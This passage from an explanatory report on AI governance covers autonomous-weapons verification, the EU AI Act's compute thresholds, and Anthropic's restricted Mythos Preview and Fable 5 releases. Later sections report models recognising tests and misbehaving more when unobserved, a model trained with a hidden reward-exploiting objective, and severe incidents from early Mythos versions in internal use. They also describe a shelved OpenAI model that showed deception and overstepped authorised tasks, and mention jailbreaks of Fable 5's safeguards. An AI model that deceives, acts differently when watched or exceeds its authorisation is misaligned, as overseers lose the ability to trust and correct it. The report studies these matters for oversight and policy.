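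Under the compromise, the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the member states must agree on which. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

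The ICRC has a point, because the hardest decision still needs the consent of the same governments that blocked it in November. But states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines. The CCW restricted but did not ban these mines in 1996, and a year later most of the world's governments banned them in a separate treaty, without the United States, Russia or China. The ban greatly reduced the number of victims, but several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because they fear Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses.

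### Checking a software setting

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than missile silos or chemical stocks, which inspectors can count or measure. The same drone, with the same camera and warhead, may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, and the difference can be one software setting. Even if an inspector found the approval step switched on, a later update could switch it off. Wreckage from a strike may not show whether anyone approved the attack.

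Reading the code would help only if inspectors could also confirm that every weapon ran the version they had read. Few armies would allow either, since the code would show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of its sensor data and the operator's commands. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the contents. If investigators later asked about a strike, the state would hand over the record, and they could detect tampering because any alteration would change the fingerprint. A state could still evade the scheme by not declaring some of its weapons.

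Rules on visible features are easier to check. Outsiders can sometimes tell how long a drone can fly, or whether it carries a charge suited to killing people rather than destroying vehicles. A weapons treaty can also do some good without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers doesn't provide for them, yet armies have not adopted those weapons. But that ban came before anyone had used the lasers in battle, and they were less useful than a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

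### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its Claude models by contract. It had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the models were running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

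Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons without human oversight, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The published terms ruled out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control.

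That condition is weaker than it may sound, because Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to attack without human approval once it has passed review, and the department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's limit did not depend on Pentagon policy. The government's objection to that limit is still serious, since elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how a country fights. A contract also binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon had others.

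Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and one designation on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After the two rulings, Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts that spring but could work with other federal agencies.

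## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on every company that supplies general-purpose models in the EU's 27 member countries. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The rules are strictest for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them.

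### Why sorting by use failed

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product safety law that sorted AI systems by their intended use, and the final law keeps this approach. According to the Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It treats other uses as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the law places no duties on most other systems, such as spam filters.

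A program sold for sorting job applications fits easily into this scheme, but a general-purpose model does not, because its developer may have no particular use in mind. If the law considered only the uses the developer intended, the developer would have almost no duties, and a small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have to vouch for training and testing it had never seen. If the law considered every possible use, the developer would have to prove the model safe for hiring, exams, credit and policing, even if every customer used it to write advertisements.

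OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU governments and the European Parliament were still working on the proposed AI Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise reached that December added Chapter V, which regulates general-purpose models whatever their use. The Act still regulates products built with these models according to their use. If a software firm makes a recruitment tool from an OpenAI model, OpenAI has the duties in Chapter V and the software firm has the duties for high-risk systems.

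The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, meet standards of accuracy and security, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Some deployers will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

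Until December 2027, the Act puts more duties on the model behind a recruitment tool than on the tool itself, the reverse of the original plan. Discrimination and data protection laws still cover the tool.

### Duties of developers

The duties in Chapter V fall on a model's "provider", the company that places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider is usually the developer and can be based in any country. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A speech transcription model trained with ten times that much compute would still fall outside the definition if it could do nothing else well.

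Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Some open-weight models are exempt from part of this list.

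The Act has further rules for models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. Its developer must also:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
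- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Evaluation, risk reduction and security correspond to the three problems Anderljung and colleagues identified: unexpected capabilities, unsafe deployment and proliferation. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters to an outside system.

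The duties to assess and reduce risk begin with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities and continue through every later update. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The arithmetic of 10^25

A developer can estimate the training compute of most language models from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

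| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 is at almost four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 reaches only a third of it. The DeepSeek-V3 figure counts only the 37 billion parameters the model uses for any one token. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they recommend the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

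A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $11 million.

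Developers must count all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to write all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model whose outputs they used as training data.

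Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have trained a model slightly over the threshold. The developer must keep checking the model's total compute after the main training run, since later fine-tuning can push it over the threshold.

### Rebutting the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that its model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run starts. The notification can therefore arrive months before anyone can test the finished model.

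The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or predicted scores on standard tests. Evidence of good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as proof that there is none. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

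The most promising argument is that the model is not very capable by current standards. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what has been recorded in the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023 but probably isn't now. The procedure can therefore correct for a threshold that has become too low, but only one model at a time.

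The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and access to tools. It also considers reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, according to the criteria reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission could therefore designate DeepSeek-V3 despite its low training compute. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

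### Companies that modify a model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models made by others. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Few companies could afford that, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. A company whose modification does meet it must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the extra duties.

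The one-third rule is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it is a poor guide to danger. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, some 500,000 times less than the one-third figure, yet it could remove many of the model's safeguards. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, since the figure is not binding. But it would first have to learn about the modification, and a small company that stays below the figure has no reason to report it.

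According to the guidelines, the rule exists because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is reasonable to expect for a common type of fine-tuning, especially if customers do it on the developer's own computers.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is acceptable. Thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

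A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, a document describing which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model fails. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must set measurable limits on acceptable risk in advance and release a model only if every risk is within them. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, but the company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

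This approach combines management duties, which Coglianese and Crum recommended, with something close to a safety case. Its main weakness is that each company decides how much risk to accept. Setting the limits in advance at least makes it harder to loosen them when a release date approaches. The public can't easily judge the result, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in some cases.

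Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. The European Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the Code and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. It checks mainly whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce their fines to reflect what they have done. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only following formal European standards can do that, and the Code is a substitute until those standards are ready.

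### Fines and enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times what Cruise paid in penalties.

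The Commission has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By late November, the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

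Officials still depend heavily on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The Commission can begin checking these claims by using its power to demand documents. Electricity bills, cloud contracts and chip purchases could reveal a large training run that a company had not declared, though they would be much less useful for a model just below the threshold.

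### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The computation threshold is useful only if it picks out models that might be dangerous when better evidence is unavailable, since a large number of calculations does not itself make a model dangerous. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after it is on the market.

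Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. Outsiders can partly check it, because a large run needs thousands of chips. Because that much compute is expensive, the thresholds also exclude universities and small companies. Tests of dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages, since they require a trained model and their results depend on the tester's skill. But Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve attention, and then using tests to determine which precautions the developer should take.

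Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B within a year of Falcon's release. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much training compute.

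Better training methods are one reason for such reversals. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued after the Act came into force in August 2024, then by December 2026 a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could match one that had needed 10^25, using about an eleventh of the compute.

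Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by a model with 500 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating those one trillion tokens takes another 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model.

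Developers now use a lot of compute after the main training run to train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming tasks. The Act counts this compute, although 6 × P × D leaves it out if D covers only the original training text. But the Act doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer a question. With the same training compute, a model may solve much harder problems if it can reason for an hour instead of a few seconds, or try a task a hundred times and keep the best result.

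These objections are strong against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against using it as a filter. The EU mostly follows Heim and Koessler, since crossing the threshold leads to testing rather than a ban. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because its developer then has no duty under the Act to look for systemic risks. The Commission can correct that error by designating the model, but only after officials notice it, and its small staff cannot examine every model. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities and is looking for other measures that small companies could easily use.

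### Where to put the line

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A rule aimed at a handful of companies could therefore cover many ordinary products.

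The EU cannot use a single compute threshold both to track the most advanced models and to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Raising the threshold over time makes sense for the first aim, which the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests is the intended one. But the ability to help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when newer models can do more. If the aim is to catch every model with that ability, there is reason to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

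Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts as the field changes, such as one that covers a set percentage of new models, alongside an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload that a small office could plan for. But a developer's duties would then depend on what its rivals had trained, which it might not know.

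The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier models rather than each model that passes a threshold. A law might, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In a similar way, financial regulators already supervise a large bank as a whole instead of only approving its individual products.

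This would avoid many disputes over what counts as training compute. A small distilled model from a large developer would be covered, as would a model that becomes dangerous only when given hours to reason. The rules could also cover issues not tied to a single model, such as the security of research secrets, the treatment of employees who raise concerns, and internal deployment (a developer's use of models inside the company), which the Act covers only in some circumstances.

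A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies. A small company that distils a rival's model, or discovers a much cheaper training method, could build something dangerous while spending far less than $1 billion. A retailer might exceed that sum by developing software for its warehouses. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, so the law would need to count that spending together. Requiring both high spending and a model above a compute threshold would exclude the retailer, but it would still miss the small company. California combines the two approaches, with heavier duties for frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

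The EU decides which companies to cover based on their models, but the Code already regulates part of how those companies run themselves. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The assurance role resembles the internal audit team that Schuett proposed, and senior management could capture it in the same way.

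## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to release a model

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with new safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed restrictions that led the company to withdraw it until 1 July. American law did not require Anthropic to get approval for either release.

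### The restricted release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The model found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times.

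The same skill helps people repair software and attack it, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety assessment of Mythos Preview, states that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed whether the model could help make known or novel chemical and biological weapons, act against its developer's intentions, or greatly speed up AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Hacking was not among these risks, so someone who knew only the framework could not have predicted the decision to hold the model back.

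### How big the jump was

*ExploitGym*, a set of tests by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest comparison between models. It contains 898 cases, each based on a real flaw in widely used software. An AI agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to write an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to run code without permission. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret value that only such an attack can reach. A second AI agent checks that the first used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

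| Model | Solved, of 898 | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

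Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and the new model solved ten times as many cases. The testers disabled the models' safeguards and, for these results, also the standard defences that protect real computers. Turning those defences on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero. But the benchmark's developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview solved between 25% and 29% of the solvable cases.

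Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a program for transferring data, which earlier AI tools had already searched.

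Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Ten runs each are too few to show which of the two is better, and Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

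In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model fit the existing trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. He still thought its hacking skills had crossed a dangerous threshold. These views are compatible because steady improvement can carry a model past the point at which its attacks begin to work.

### What can be forecast from scale

Developers can forecast a model's average error quite well. During training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and its "loss" measures how wrong its predictions are on average. The loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

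loss = c + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and researchers estimate a, b and c from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor c. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A forecast of the loss does not show which tasks the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters.

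Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for a near miss. If a task needs k correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of complete success is

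p^k

On a task with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 95% it does so 36% of the time. Scoring with partial credit would show a gradual improvement.

An exploit is also a chain of steps that fails if any one of them fails. If every ExploitGym case took 20 equally hard steps, the success rate per step would have to rise from 81.5% to 91.6% to increase the number of solved cases from 15 to 157. Real exploits vary much more, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability could produce a tenfold jump in successful attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore less reassuring for a regulator than for a scientist, because attackers get no partial credit and victims care only about whether the attack succeeds.

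Later research suggests that particular abilities are still hard to forecast. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities still appeared abruptly under smoother scoring, once the model's loss fell below a certain level. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier forecasts in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) had more success by fine-tuning small models on a task to see how close the models were to learning it. In some cases, this let the researchers predict an ability that would appear with four times as much compute. The method could give developers useful warning, but only about abilities they have thought to check.

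### What tests before release can show

Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly. This can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only reflect how they tested it. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer cases than the older Opus 4.6. It also spent an average of 14 minutes on each case, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, which suggests that it often gave up or declined early rather than that it had become worse at hacking. A patient attacker with better prompts and more than two hours might get much further.

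Short tests can also miss behaviour that develops over long tasks. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours testing whether the model was likely to damage the company's own systems, and the model passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Internal use was therefore a further test, with the company's own network at risk. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved.

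A different problem arises when models can tell that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random example from a test as more test-like than a random example from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

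Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that recognising a test can change what a model does, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the share of cases in which it secretly broke a rule or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. It misbehaved more when the researchers removed such remarks from its written reasoning, and less when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

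Newer models do not always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from one set of tests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test, according to the blog monkfrom.earth.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, which might show what it is doing even when its answers do not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, which shows that a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about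 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Interpretability can also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it thought it was being tested. By changing its internal activity during a test, they could make it write as it would in real use. Anthropic tried a similar technique on Mythos Preview, suppressing its internal representations of being tested. This gives regulators a useful way to check a good test result. If the model behaves worse when its awareness of the test is suppressed, the original result overstated how well it behaves.

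A model that behaves just as well after this treatment may still have a hidden flaw, because researchers may have suppressed only part of what lets it recognise the test. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested how well investigators can find a planted flaw. Four teams examined a model that the researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Officials therefore have good reason to demand more access than an ordinary customer gets. But the exercise was fairly small and involved only one planted objective. No method can yet certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective or dangerous ability, so interpretability can add to a safety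 case but cannot replace the other evidence in it.

### Fable 5 and the June suspension

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. With Fable 5, separate AI programs called classifiers check each conversation for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

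Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Even if every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the rule for clean test records would show only that testers find such a technique less than once in about 330 hours. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so attackers could soon spend far longer trying. Anthropic expected somebody to succeed eventually and relied on monitoring to catch them.

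On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

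The parties disagreed about what this proved. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order removed a product for a capability that other products on sale also had. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had no official finding to check.

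The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computers. Anthropic also promised to give federal officials early access to future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In October the company set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer restrictions for those it has vetted.

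### Who decides in the United States and Britain

An American developer ordinarily decides when to release a model by applying its own safety framework. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, but the company still chooses the tests and the pass mark. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

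These cases are evidence that competition does not always make companies release what they have built. They also show how much depends on each company's judgement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do, while GPT-5.5, which solved three quarters as many ExploitGym cases, went on general sale with safeguards. Outsiders have no common standard for judging whether one company was too cautious or the other too bold.

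Government institutes can test models but cannot stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get early access to models through voluntary agreements. CAISI concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The institutes have no product to sell and can compare models from rival companies, which the companies cannot easily do themselves, but they depend on developers for access and testing time.

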